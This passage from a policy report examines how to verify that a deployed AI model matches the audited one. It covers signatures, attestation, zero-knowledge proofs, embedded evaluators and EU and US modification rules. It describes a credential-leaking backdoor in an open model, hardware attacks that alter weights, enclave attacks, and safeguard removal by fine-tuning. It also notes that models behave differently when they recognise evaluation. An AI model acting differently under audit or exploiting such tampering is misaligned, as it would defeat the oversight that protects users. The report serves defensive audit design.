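Signing the model file is much cheaper. The developer hashes the weights and signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone who downloads the file can check the signature with the public key. Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend doing this before testing a model's behaviour, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026). They argue that testing cannot establish which file you have. Statistical identity tests for hosted models likewise only make an answer more or less likely.

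A valid signature shows that the file is the one its signer published, but not that the signer is trustworthy. Researchers at the security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in a copy of an open model from Alibaba, which then leaked project credentials when triggered. That copy would fail a check against a signature from Alibaba. But if whoever altered it published it under a new name with their own signature, that signature would be valid.

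Many downloaded models lack even this protection. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) reports that many model repositories offer limited cryptographic assurance of where a model came from or how it has changed. Companies also rarely record what they do to a model after downloading it.

Users of a hosted model never receive the file, so a signature on it does not help them.

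The company OPAQUE has combined encrypted weights with attestation in a draft standard called the Weight Custody Manifest. A developer that sends its model to a customer's data centre keeps the weights encrypted, and a separate service releases the key only to a machine whose attestation meets the agreed conditions. If those conditions required the safety classifier, the customer could not get the key for a system without it. OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on real NVIDIA, AMD and Intel hardware (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*). But the public demonstration uses synthetic evidence, so passing its 91 tests confirms only that the program's logic works.

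### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof can show that someone did a computation correctly without revealing the secret data they used. The provider first publishes a commitment to its weights, which fixes the weights without revealing them. With each answer, it gives a proof that those weights produced that answer from the user's prompt. Users do not have to trust a chip maker. If somebody alters the weights in the computer's memory, the provider can no longer produce a valid proof.

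The drawback is that proofs take a long time to produce. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) explains that checking a proof takes little computation, so most research aims to speed up the provider's work of producing it. *DiFR* (2025) cites one method that took about 44 minutes per token for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. A specialised system called zkLLM took 803 seconds per token for the 13-billion version, so proving an answer of 2,000 tokens would take about 18 days.

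*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM took 388.3 seconds to produce a proof for the 7-billion-parameter model and 2.36 seconds to check it. That proving time is far too slow for a chatbot but might be acceptable for an audit. If each multiple-choice answer needs one such proof, proving 500 answers would take about 54 hours.

Faster methods have drawbacks. The same paper describes an alternative that commits to a whole computation in 5.8 milliseconds and takes about 12 milliseconds to check, but it relies on weaker assumptions than standard cryptography, and each proof reveals some of the weights. *NanoZK* (2026) splits the proof by layer so that many machines can work on it at once. Its proofs are only about 6.9 kilobytes per layer, but that figure is for models much narrower than those behind modern chatbots.

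*zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a system that takes 206 seconds to commit to a model's weights, 41 to 59 seconds to produce a proof and less than half a second to check it. The system certifies the outcome of training by evaluating the finished model once, so it doesn't cover the answers that users receive. A certificate that a developer produces once per release could still be useful to an auditor.

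| Method | What a successful check establishes | Whom the user has to trust | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed file | This file is the one the signer published | The signer | Very little |
| Attestation | An enclave with these measurements produced this answer | The chip maker, and whoever has physical access | From a few per cent, by NVIDIA's figures, to 48 times in the Cambridge prototype |
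| Zero-knowledge proof | The committed weights produced this answer | Nobody, if the mathematics and the software are sound | Minutes of computing per token |

A zero-knowledge proof has the same gaps in coverage as a hash. It covers the system prompt only if the statement being proved includes the prompt, and it remains valid when a jailbreak gets the right model to give a harmful answer.

For now, attestation is the only one of the three that could plausibly cover every answer from a large hosted model. Its weaknesses matter more because there is no practical alternative.

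### Trust in the chip maker

A chip maker could issue a certificate for a fake chip, and a government might be able to force it to. Users could not tell the fake chip's statements from real ones. In the Cambridge prototype, users have to trust AWS both to run the computers and to vouch for the enclaves.

Using graphics processors means trusting another company. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) explains that NVIDIA's protection works only alongside an enclave on the main processor, such as Intel's or AMD's. The researchers tested how securely NVIDIA's system starts up and protects data, and reported their findings to the company. Such outside scrutiny is valuable because many of these platforms come with little documentation, as Schnabl and colleagues found.

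Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on hardware from several makers. A user who accepts the result only if all the runs agree is then safe unless every maker is dishonest or compromised. But the provider's weights and the auditor's test questions have to go into every enclave, and a single broken enclave can leak them, so using more makers increases the risk of a leak.

### Physical and side-channel attacks

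Intel, AMD and NVIDIA all exclude physical attacks from the threats they say their enclaves can withstand, and *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* reports that a cheap physical attack called TEE.fail defeated the latest protections from all three. This is a serious problem for audits because the provider being audited may own the machines and have physical access to them. A bank that rents an enclave mostly worries about hackers and dishonest administrators, but an auditor also has to worry about the provider itself.

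Pogorelec points out that nobody can tell from a valid signature whether an attacker has extracted the signing key from the hardware. Anyone with the key could run a different model and sign a statement that the audited one was running. The chip maker can revoke a stolen key, but only after somebody discovers the theft.

The chip makers' exclusion is reasonable if someone other than the provider controls access to the machines. An auditor could require the service to run in a data centre that the provider's staff cannot enter, or inspect the provider's own building and seal the servers. Large developers that own their data centres may object to both.

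In a side-channel attack, the attacker infers secrets from indirect signs, such as how long a computation takes. This mainly threatens the secrecy of the weights and questions, though it could also undermine the proof if it exposed a signing key. Defenders reply that attestation helps with recovery, because the signed statement identifies the software version and users can reject versions with known flaws. That does not help with flaws that nobody has reported.

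### Tampering below the measured software

On 29 October 2026, the security company Eclypsium published research on altering an AI model through the hardware it runs on. According to *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*, a CNN report carried by Scripps News, the researchers remotely changed the weights a model was using. The altered model gave a much higher probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another test, a model on tampered hardware told someone with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital.

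A model depends on many components besides the main processor, including firmware, memory controllers and the small computers that manage servers. In *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, Geller (2026) quotes Eclypsium's warning that a subtle change could bias a model towards "generating a specific insecure pattern" when it writes code. Such a change would be much harder to notice than bad medical advice.

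Checking the file would not detect this kind of tampering. In the pharmacist's example, the enclave hashes the weights as it loads them. If someone could change a weight in memory an hour later, the file would still hash to 6d2f and the signed statements would still name the audited model.

An enclave is supposed to prevent that change by blocking the rest of the machine from accessing the enclave's memory. Scripps News does not report that Eclypsium broke into an enclave. The attack also worked only when certain security settings were off and the attacker had access to particular support hardware. The research is therefore strong evidence against relying on file hashes on ordinary servers, but weaker evidence against relying on a properly configured enclave.

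NVIDIA, which worked with Eclypsium on the demonstration, said that the work revealed nothing new to the industry and that strong memory protections can block the attack. Two independent hardware experts who reviewed the work for CNN considered it credible. Eclypsium benefits from the attention because it sells products that protect such hardware, but it largely agrees with NVIDIA. It says that defences exist and that their effectiveness depends on how people configure them.

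An auditor therefore needs proof that the protections were on, as well as proof of which model was running. Newer products measure more of the machine. Help Net Security's *Spectro Cloud previews PaletteAI Agent Launchpad for air-gapped AI deployments* (2026) describes one that attests the main processor, the graphics processor, the firmware and the BIOS (the program that starts the computer). Measuring more parts means more routine updates will cause a mismatch. Somebody has to approve each new firmware version promptly, or users will get used to ignoring failed checks.

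## Checks after approval: vehicles, gaming machines, medical AI and embedded evaluators

Regulators of cars, slot machines and medical devices have long had to approve new software and check that the approved version is the one in use. Some of their methods would suit AI systems. But a version check would not have caught the best-known failure, at Volkswagen, because the cars on the road ran the same software as the cars that passed the test.

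### Volkswagen's two calibrations

The official US emissions test took place in a laboratory, where a car's wheels turned on rollers while a driver followed a fixed schedule of speeds. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected this test from signals such as steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's notice of violation of 18 September 2015. If these matched the test, the emission controls worked fully. On the road, the software switched to a calibration that made them much less effective.

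Researchers at West Virginia University found the difference by fitting portable measuring equipment to three diesel cars and driving them on five routes, in a study that the International Council on Clean Transportation published in May 2014. The US limit for nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs and help to form smog, was 0.043 grams per kilometre. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit, or up to about 1.5 grams per kilometre, and a Volkswagen Passat emitted 5 to 20 times as much as allowed. A BMW generally stayed at or below the limit, so a diesel car could comply on the road.

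Volkswagen took another 16 months to admit what it had done. It first blamed technical problems, and in December 2014 it recalled about 500,000 cars for a software update. California's regulator retested the updated cars in 2015 and found that their emissions were still far too high. The two regulators then refused to approve the 2016 models without an explanation, and Volkswagen admitted the deception on 3 September 2015. The EPA issued a notice covering about 482,000 cars, which it said emitted up to 40 times the limit. Volkswagen later said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

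An inspector comparing hashes would have found nothing wrong, because the cheating software was part of the approved configuration. Identity held, but validity failed.

The EU had been developing a road test since 2011, and from September 2017 new car models had to pass it. Because results vary with traffic and weather, a diesel car could at first emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit of 80 milligrams per kilometre. The allowance for new models fell to 1.43 times the limit in January 2020. Regulation (EU) 2018/858, which has applied since September 2020, added checks on vehicles already on the market. Each member state has to test at least one vehicle for every 40,000 new ones registered the year before. The European Commission can also run its own tests and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per car.

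An auditor can imitate the road test by querying a chatbot from undercover accounts or by examining a sample of real conversations. Setting a pass mark is harder, because a chatbot can fail in many ways, while nitrogen oxides are one quantity with one limit. An AI model may also learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write code to detect the test. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites joint work with OpenAI showing that models' awareness of being evaluated affects their behaviour.

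### A slot machine inspection in Nevada

Casinos have an obvious motive to alter a slot machine after its approval, and so do dishonest employees and players. In Nevada, a manufacturer needs the state's approval before casinos can offer a new machine, and again before it changes an approved one. The Nevada Gaming Control Board's technical standards also require a machine with rewritable storage to do four things:

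1. It checks that every program component is an authentic copy of the approved one, with an error rate below 1 in 10³⁸, and refuses to run if any component fails.
2. It searches unused storage for programs that should not be there, and stops play if it finds one.
3. It records at least the last ten changes to its programs, with the date, the time, the component and the reason.
4. It lets an inspector verify the programs on demand through a communication port.

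For the last check, the inspector enters a key they choose. The machine hashes its programs together with the key, and the inspector compares the result with the one the approved software should give. A new key prevents a rigged machine from simply storing the correct hash and displaying it, because the machine needs the approved program to compute the hash. Someone could still keep an untouched copy of that program on the machine just for inspections, which is one reason to search the unused storage. The standards also require the part that produces the hash to be on a read-only chip, which inspectors can authenticate separately.

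Inspectors' equipment needs protection too. In the early 1990s Ronald Harris, a programmer at the Board, tampered with the equipment that inspectors used, so that checking a machine could install his cheat on it. He was caught in 1995 only after an accomplice won $100,000 at keno in Atlantic City. Anyone who builds software to verify AI models should expect attackers to target it, because a compromised checking tool could tamper with the models it checks.

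A regulator could hold the hash of an approved AI model in the same way, and use attestation where a gaming inspector visits the casino floor. But the inspector learns much more from a matching hash than the AI regulator would. Nevada requires each machine to return at least 75% of the money wagered in the long run, and examiners can calculate the expected return from the approved program. A matching hash shows that the calculation still applies. Nobody can calculate from a model's weights how it will respond to every request, so a matching hash shows only that the auditor's findings still apply, and those findings don't cover everything the model might do.

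### Software numbers under UN Regulation 156

Carmakers now send updates to vehicles over the internet, whereas a slot machine may run one program for years. UN Regulation 156, in force since January 2021, sets out how carmakers can send these updates without losing their approvals. The EU has required compliance for new vehicle types since July 2022 and for all new vehicles since July 2024.

The regulation uses a software identification number called the RXSWIN, where X stands for the number of the regulation under which an authority approved part of the vehicle. Steering falls under Regulation 79, for example, so the steering software has an R79SWIN. For each RXSWIN, the manufacturer keeps a register of the software versions before and after every update, with data for checking their integrity. An inspector can read the number from the vehicle through a standard port and look it up.

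Before sending an update, the manufacturer must assess whether the update affects anything an authority has approved. If an update changes the behaviour of the steering assistance enough to require an extended or new approval, the manufacturer must obtain that approval and change the number. A new colour scheme for the radio needs neither, though the manufacturer still records its assessment. The vehicle must verify that each update is authentic. If an update over the internet fails, the vehicle must return to the previous version or enter a safe state.

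The number is a label the manufacturer assigns, so reading it proves less than hashing the software. The manufacturer also initially decides whether an update matters to an approval. Authorities check the process behind that decision and certify it for up to three years, but they don't review every update.

AI providers could adopt the register and the numbers fairly easily, but sorting the updates would be much harder. Engineers can usually keep a car's radio separate from its steering, whereas a change to a language model's weights can affect all its behaviour. Hossain and colleagues found in TamperBench that even training on harmless data can weaken safeguards. A provider could reasonably give separate numbers to the system prompt, the classifiers and the tools, but any change to the weights should count as relevant to every finding until tests show otherwise.

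### Approving a range of changes in advance

Medical software that uses AI has a similar problem, because its makers want to retrain it on new data. In December 2022 the US Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explicit power to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without a new application for each.

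In its final guidance of December 2024, the FDA asks for a plan with three parts. The first describes the planned changes. The second sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they interact. The device must keep its intended use, and a change that departs from the plan generally needs a new application.

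Suppose a company sells software that looks for collapsed lungs on adults' chest X-rays. Its approved plan allows retraining every three months on X-rays from the same types of scanner. The company may release a new version only if false alarms do not increase and the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate is at least 90%. The test set includes 500 X-rays of collapsed lungs. All the details are invented:

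| Proposed change | Result | What the company may do |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain on new adult X-rays | Finds 470 of 500 (94%); lower end about 91.9%; no more false alarms | Release it under the plan |
| Retrain again the next quarter | Finds 455 of 500 (91%); lower end about 88.5% | Keep the old version |
| Extend the software to children's X-rays | Finds 98% in the company's tests | Apply to the FDA, because the plan covers only adults |

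The version with a measured detection rate of 91% fails, despite exceeding 90%, because the sample leaves too much uncertainty about its true rate. The children's version scores better but still needs a new application because there is no agreed way to test it.

Plans like this would help with the lack of consensus that Brundage and colleagues identified on how large a change should trigger a new certification. The two sides can agree in advance on the kind of change and the test it must pass. Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 would have suited such a plan. Anthropic and the government could have agreed beforehand on how many known attacks a retrained classifier had to block and how many ordinary coding requests it could wrongly refuse.

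A company that keeps retrying the same test may eventually pass by luck. If a slightly inadequate version has a 5% chance of passing and the company submits 20 such versions with independent results, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The regulator can limit the number of attempts or replace the test cases.

The main difficulty in writing such a plan for a chatbot's weights is describing the range of allowed changes. The X-ray software has one task and one kind of input, so the company can learn a lot by testing it on a few thousand images. A general-purpose model has no fixed list of tasks, and a plan that covered only the abilities somebody thought to test could allow a change that adds a dangerous new one. For now, these plans seem better suited to classifiers and other narrow parts of an AI system.

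### Evaluators inside the company

Road tests and casino inspections take place after a product reaches the public. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting outsiders also watch its models during development. He promised a team of embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess training processes as well as finished models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match this commitment.

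On 15 October, in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company said that it had begun giving this access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models. OpenAI announced a set of pilots on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Three of the arrangements are described in enough detail to compare:

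| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and duration | Six people, from October 2026 | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected internal tests and many transcripts |
| Limits | No customer data or legally privileged material, and normally no model architecture | OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons | OpenAI decides on each request for more |
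| Publication | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute in public | Redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Redactions, and no results about internal-only models |

NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* and Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* describe the terms of METR's access. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague. It withholds the model architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors, but says it will generally try to share the architecture when the stakes justify it.

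METR's work at OpenAI is narrower. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run (training that rewards a model for good results). METR can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz compares Goodfire's role to contract work.

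Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. That fairly describes a pilot, but with access this limited, OpenAI has not yet kept Altman's promise.

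OpenAI also does not say that the assessors in its pilots will confirm that the public service runs the configuration they examined, which is an important check for unauthorised modification. It says they will examine training, internal use, monitoring and OpenAI's own tests. An embedded evaluator would be well placed to make this check by comparing deployment records with the approved versions.

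### Who chooses the evidence

OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo's team can talk to. If any other employee approaches the team, the team has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to more people.

Suppose 4 of a company's 200 engineers know about an unapproved change. An evaluator who interviews 30 engineers chosen at random has a 48% chance of meeting at least one of the four. If the company chooses the 30, it can reduce that chance to zero. An engineer who wants to report the change would normally look for the evaluator, so requiring the company to be involved removes one of the main advantages of having an evaluator on site.

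Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can verify it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, but it also gives the company some control over whether evidence against it is published. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

Transluce will report which of its requests OpenAI approved or declined. It will also give its complete findings, including anything OpenAI removes from the public version, to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee can then see whether the redactions hid anything important, although the committee is itself part of the organisation being examined.

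### A first test of the redaction rules

In November, METR published two reports on Anthropic that show how such terms can work in practice. They came from a separate project that began before Amodei's pledge. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR studied internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed staff to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

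METR also disputed Anthropic's public risk report of August, concluding that it "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. METR published even though the timing was awkward for Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public that month.

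Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could state its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. In a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would show others how to go faster.

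Secrecy is a much bigger obstacle in AI evaluation than in casino inspection. Nevada's inspectors can keep a machine's code secret because the public only needs to know that the code matches the approved version. An AI evaluator often has to judge what ambiguous evidence means, and outsiders can't assess that judgement without seeing the evidence. One remedy is to give a second evaluator the same unredacted material and publish whether the two agree.

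Evaluators can also leak secrets without meaning to. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for public models and later probed its systems. It believes they did not reach anything sensitive, but a nonprofit that holds several developers' secrets is an attractive target.

### No power to stop a release

Volkswagen confessed when regulators refused to approve its next models. The embedded evaluators can't block a release or fine a company, though they can criticise it in public. Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

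Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside large banks. Those supervisors work for agencies with legal powers over the bank, and Anthropic concedes that the comparison is imperfect. Publicity can still put pressure on a company that is about to sell shares or has customers who care about safety. It works less well if the company can end the arrangement after a bad report, and a legal requirement for audits would reduce that risk.

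### How much deception an audit can rule out

The four AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues propose also differ in how far an audit can rule out deception by the company. The lowest level relies largely on the company's word, while the highest uses continuous verification designed to work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. Brundage and colleagues treat the first level as a starting point for frontier developers generally and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

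Volkswagen's laboratory test would have ranked near the bottom of such a scale. It measured emissions accurately, but the results applied elsewhere only if the car behaved the same way there. The people who measured emissions on the road did not have to assume that it did.

The embedded arrangements are harder to place because none of the companies has published a rating for them. The OpenAI pilots give assessors unusually deep evidence, including models' unedited reasoning, but the company selects much of it. The pilots are therefore probably better at ruling out careless mistakes than deliberate omission. METR's access at Anthropic should make omission riskier, since METR's staff can look around and talk to people over a long period. But METR still relies on systems that Anthropic runs, and a company determined to deceive could keep a project off them, so even this arrangement falls well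 short of the highest level.

A rating would show these differences to readers who won't compare the contracts. "Independent assessment" can mean six weeks of access to selected documents or open-ended access with an employee's permissions, and the two justify very different levels of trust.

### Evaluators who grow too close

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though it accepts free use of the companies' models. Transluce is not taking payment for its pilot either. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to Mowshowitz. Goodfire is said to have declined.

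Personal ties are a problem as well as money. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. He argues that the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR. The rules might well disqualify some individuals, but few people can evaluate frontier models, and many of them have friends or former colleagues at the companies. METR's November reports are also evidence that it can publish unwelcome findings despite these ties.

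Working inside the company will strengthen such ties. In a 2009 study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Columbia finance professor David Beim examined why its supervisors had missed the risks that led to the financial crisis. One person told him of seeing supervisors start to identify with the banks within three weeks. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at nuclear power plants and limits how long each can stay at one site, traditionally to seven years.

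Seven years would be far too long at an AI company, where models change every few months. Rotating one or two of METR's six people at a time would bring in fresh judgement without losing everything the team had learned. Cooling-off periods, which OpenAI's protocols include, can reduce the temptation to please a future employer.

Anthropic's confidentiality rules make outside review of the team harder. Clubic reports that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work. This limits leaks, but the colleagues best able to notice if the team becomes too trusting cannot check its reasoning. METR could clear one senior person who never works at Anthropic's offices to read the unredacted drafts and challenge them before publication.

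## What the EU AI Act and US state laws require after a modification

Anthropic and OpenAI give outside evaluators access voluntarily and can withdraw it. The EU and several US states require some checks by law, but few of their rules apply specifically because a system has been modified. Most depend on what the system is for, how much computing power was used to build it, or whether someone was hurt.

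The EU AI Act of 2024 has separate rules for AI systems and AI models. Its strictest rules for systems cover high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, scoring borrowers or guiding medical treatment. Its rules for models cover general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and add duties for models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A general chatbot is not normally high-risk, so the Act's detailed provisions on modified systems would not usually apply to a product like Grok or Fable 5.

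| Rules | Start date |
|---|---|
| EU duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 |
| EU ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without consent, or child abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 |
| EU rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit | 2 December 2027 |
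| Annual audits under Illinois's SB 315 | 2028 |
| EU rules for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems were due to apply in August 2026. In July, legislators postponed them through the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the new dates are fixed, so companies should not plan on another delay.

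High-risk systems already on the market when the rules start will fall under them only if their design later changes significantly. A recruitment tool released in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the rules for years if its maker does not significantly change its design. This gives companies a reason to keep old systems stable and to leave their flaws unfixed. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

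### When a change counts as substantial

Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, a documented check that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, human oversight and cybersecurity. A later change is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in that assessment, and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. The European Commission's *Recital 128* gives a change of operating system as an example. A substantially modified system counts as new and needs another assessment. Under Article 43(4), as reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, this holds even if the current deployer keeps using it.

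Providers don't plan for unauthorised modifications in a conformity assessment, so such a change will nearly always meet the first part of the EU AI Act's definition of a "substantial modification". Any dispute will be about whether the change affected the system's compliance or intended purpose.

Systems that keep learning in use get an exception for changes the provider assessed and documented in advance, similar to the FDA's change control plans for medical software.

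A new conformity assessment is often a self-assessment rather than an independent audit. Most providers of recruitment or credit software will assess their own systems, and of the high-risk uses the Act lists, only biometric systems may need an outside body. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that the provider can also reuse earlier tests on anything the change did not affect. CERRE is a Brussels research centre, and its paper had support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft.

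CERRE gives the example of a retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer starts using it to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and adds analysis of video recordings, the change is probably substantial. It is much less clear whether the change is substantial if the HR department only lowers the shortlist cut-off through a settings page supplied by the vendor, which affects who gets interviews without changing any code.

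The Commission is preparing guidelines on such cases. CERRE suggests that they cover changes to safety filters and "revised system prompts that unlock new capabilities", so the status of these changes, the two kinds most relevant to chatbots, is still unsettled. It wants the definition to exclude routine updates, because otherwise companies might avoid improving their systems. That position suits its corporate members, but the argument is reasonable. CERRE also proposes a periodic check on whether many small updates have added up to a substantial one. For example, a filter that loses half a percentage point of accuracy with each monthly update is six points worse after a year, though no single update looks important.

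A system can also get worse without being modified. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one vendor's software to estimate patients' risk before surgery, and a second vendor's software uses that estimate to decide when to raise an alarm afterwards. The first vendor releases a planned update that makes its estimates more accurate. The alarms may now go off at the wrong times, because the second vendor tested its software with the old estimates. Neither company has made a substantial modification, and the Act does not clearly assign responsibility for the combination.

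### Logs and protection against tampering

High-risk systems must automatically log events that help identify risks and substantial modifications. Providers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, which is much shorter than the three years an injured person may have to sue.

The Act does not require the logs to be tamper-evident, so a company could meet the logging requirement with an ordinary database that its own engineers can edit. The Omnibus gives the Commission's AI Office new powers over the systems it supervises. The Office can order a company to retain any data and documents needed to assess compliance, and it can seal records during an inspection.

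Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to withstand "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance" by exploiting vulnerabilities. This covers an intruder who changes the weights. It probably also covers jailbreaks, since they alter outputs, although a provider might argue that a paying customer who jailbreaks the system is not an unauthorised third party.

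Article 17, which requires providers to have procedures for managing modifications, is more relevant to insiders because an employee is not obviously a third party. A vendor whose staff could edit a prompt without review would have trouble showing that its procedures worked.

### How a customer becomes the provider

A company can take on the provider's duties for an AI system it did not build by putting its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or giving another system a new purpose that makes it high-risk (datalawgy, *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*).

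The initial provider then stops being the provider of that system, but must help the new one. Since the Omnibus, this help explicitly includes technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing where relevant. Failing to provide it can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The duty does not apply if the initial provider clearly stated that its product must not be turned into a high-risk system, so a sentence in the terms of use may be enough to avoid it.

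CERRE finds that a company that modifies a model has no direct duty to tell the initial provider. The provider could therefore keep publishing its audit results without knowing that a customer had built something very different on the same model. Providers with thousands of customers could not realistically monitor every use, but requiring customers to notify them of modifications would be a small burden.

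### One third of the original computing

The Act's rules for general-purpose models have their own test for when a modifier becomes a provider. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025), the modification must significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission assumes a significant change when the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original model, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*.

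A common estimate of training computing is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, about the size of the Llama 3.3 model whose safeguards the Financial Times removed, used

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

A third of that is 2.1 × 10²⁴. Now suppose a company fine-tunes all the weights on 10 million tokens, which is plenty to change how a model responds to harmful requests. That takes

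6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁷ = 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations,

or 500,000 times less than the threshold. On a processor that manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the fine-tuning would take about three hours, and reaching the threshold would take about 166 years.

The number of parameters is the same on both sides, so it cancels out. To become the provider, the company would have to train the model on a third as many tokens as the original developer did, or 5 trillion. That is nearly 17,000 times the 300 million tokens that O'Brien and colleagues used in their longest attacks.

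A modifier who does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it uses a fixed substitute threshold, which is a third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model and a third of 10²⁵ for one with systemic risk. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the substitute would be about 1/63 of the real threshold, but the three-hour fine-tuning would still use roughly 1/8,000 of the substitute.

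For most models, a modifier that crosses the threshold has fairly light duties. It must document its own changes and training data and have a copyright policy for them. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the modifier takes on all the systemic-risk duties and must notify the Commission, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

The European Commission set the threshold high on purpose. Its *General FAQ* explains that not every fine-tuned model should count as a new one and that modifiers should become providers only in exceptional circumstances. A spokesperson also noted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* that many European businesses do not develop general-purpose models of their own. Compute is also easy to measure, so a small firm can tell in minutes that it is below the threshold.

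These are good reasons to spare a company that teaches a model its product catalogue. But the amount of computing is a poor indicator of whether safeguards survived, and removing them is the modification that most clearly invalidates an audit. The alternative is to make modifiers retest the safeguards and take on duties if the results get worse. TamperBench's finding about harmless training data suggests that many ordinary businesses would fail such a test by accident. Requiring modifiers to retest and disclose the result, without giving them all of a provider's duties, would probably be a better compromise than either approach.

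### California and New York

California's SB 53 applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, about 16 times as many as were used for the 70-billion-parameter model in the example. The total includes operations used in the developer's own later fine-tuning. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have further duties, including publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

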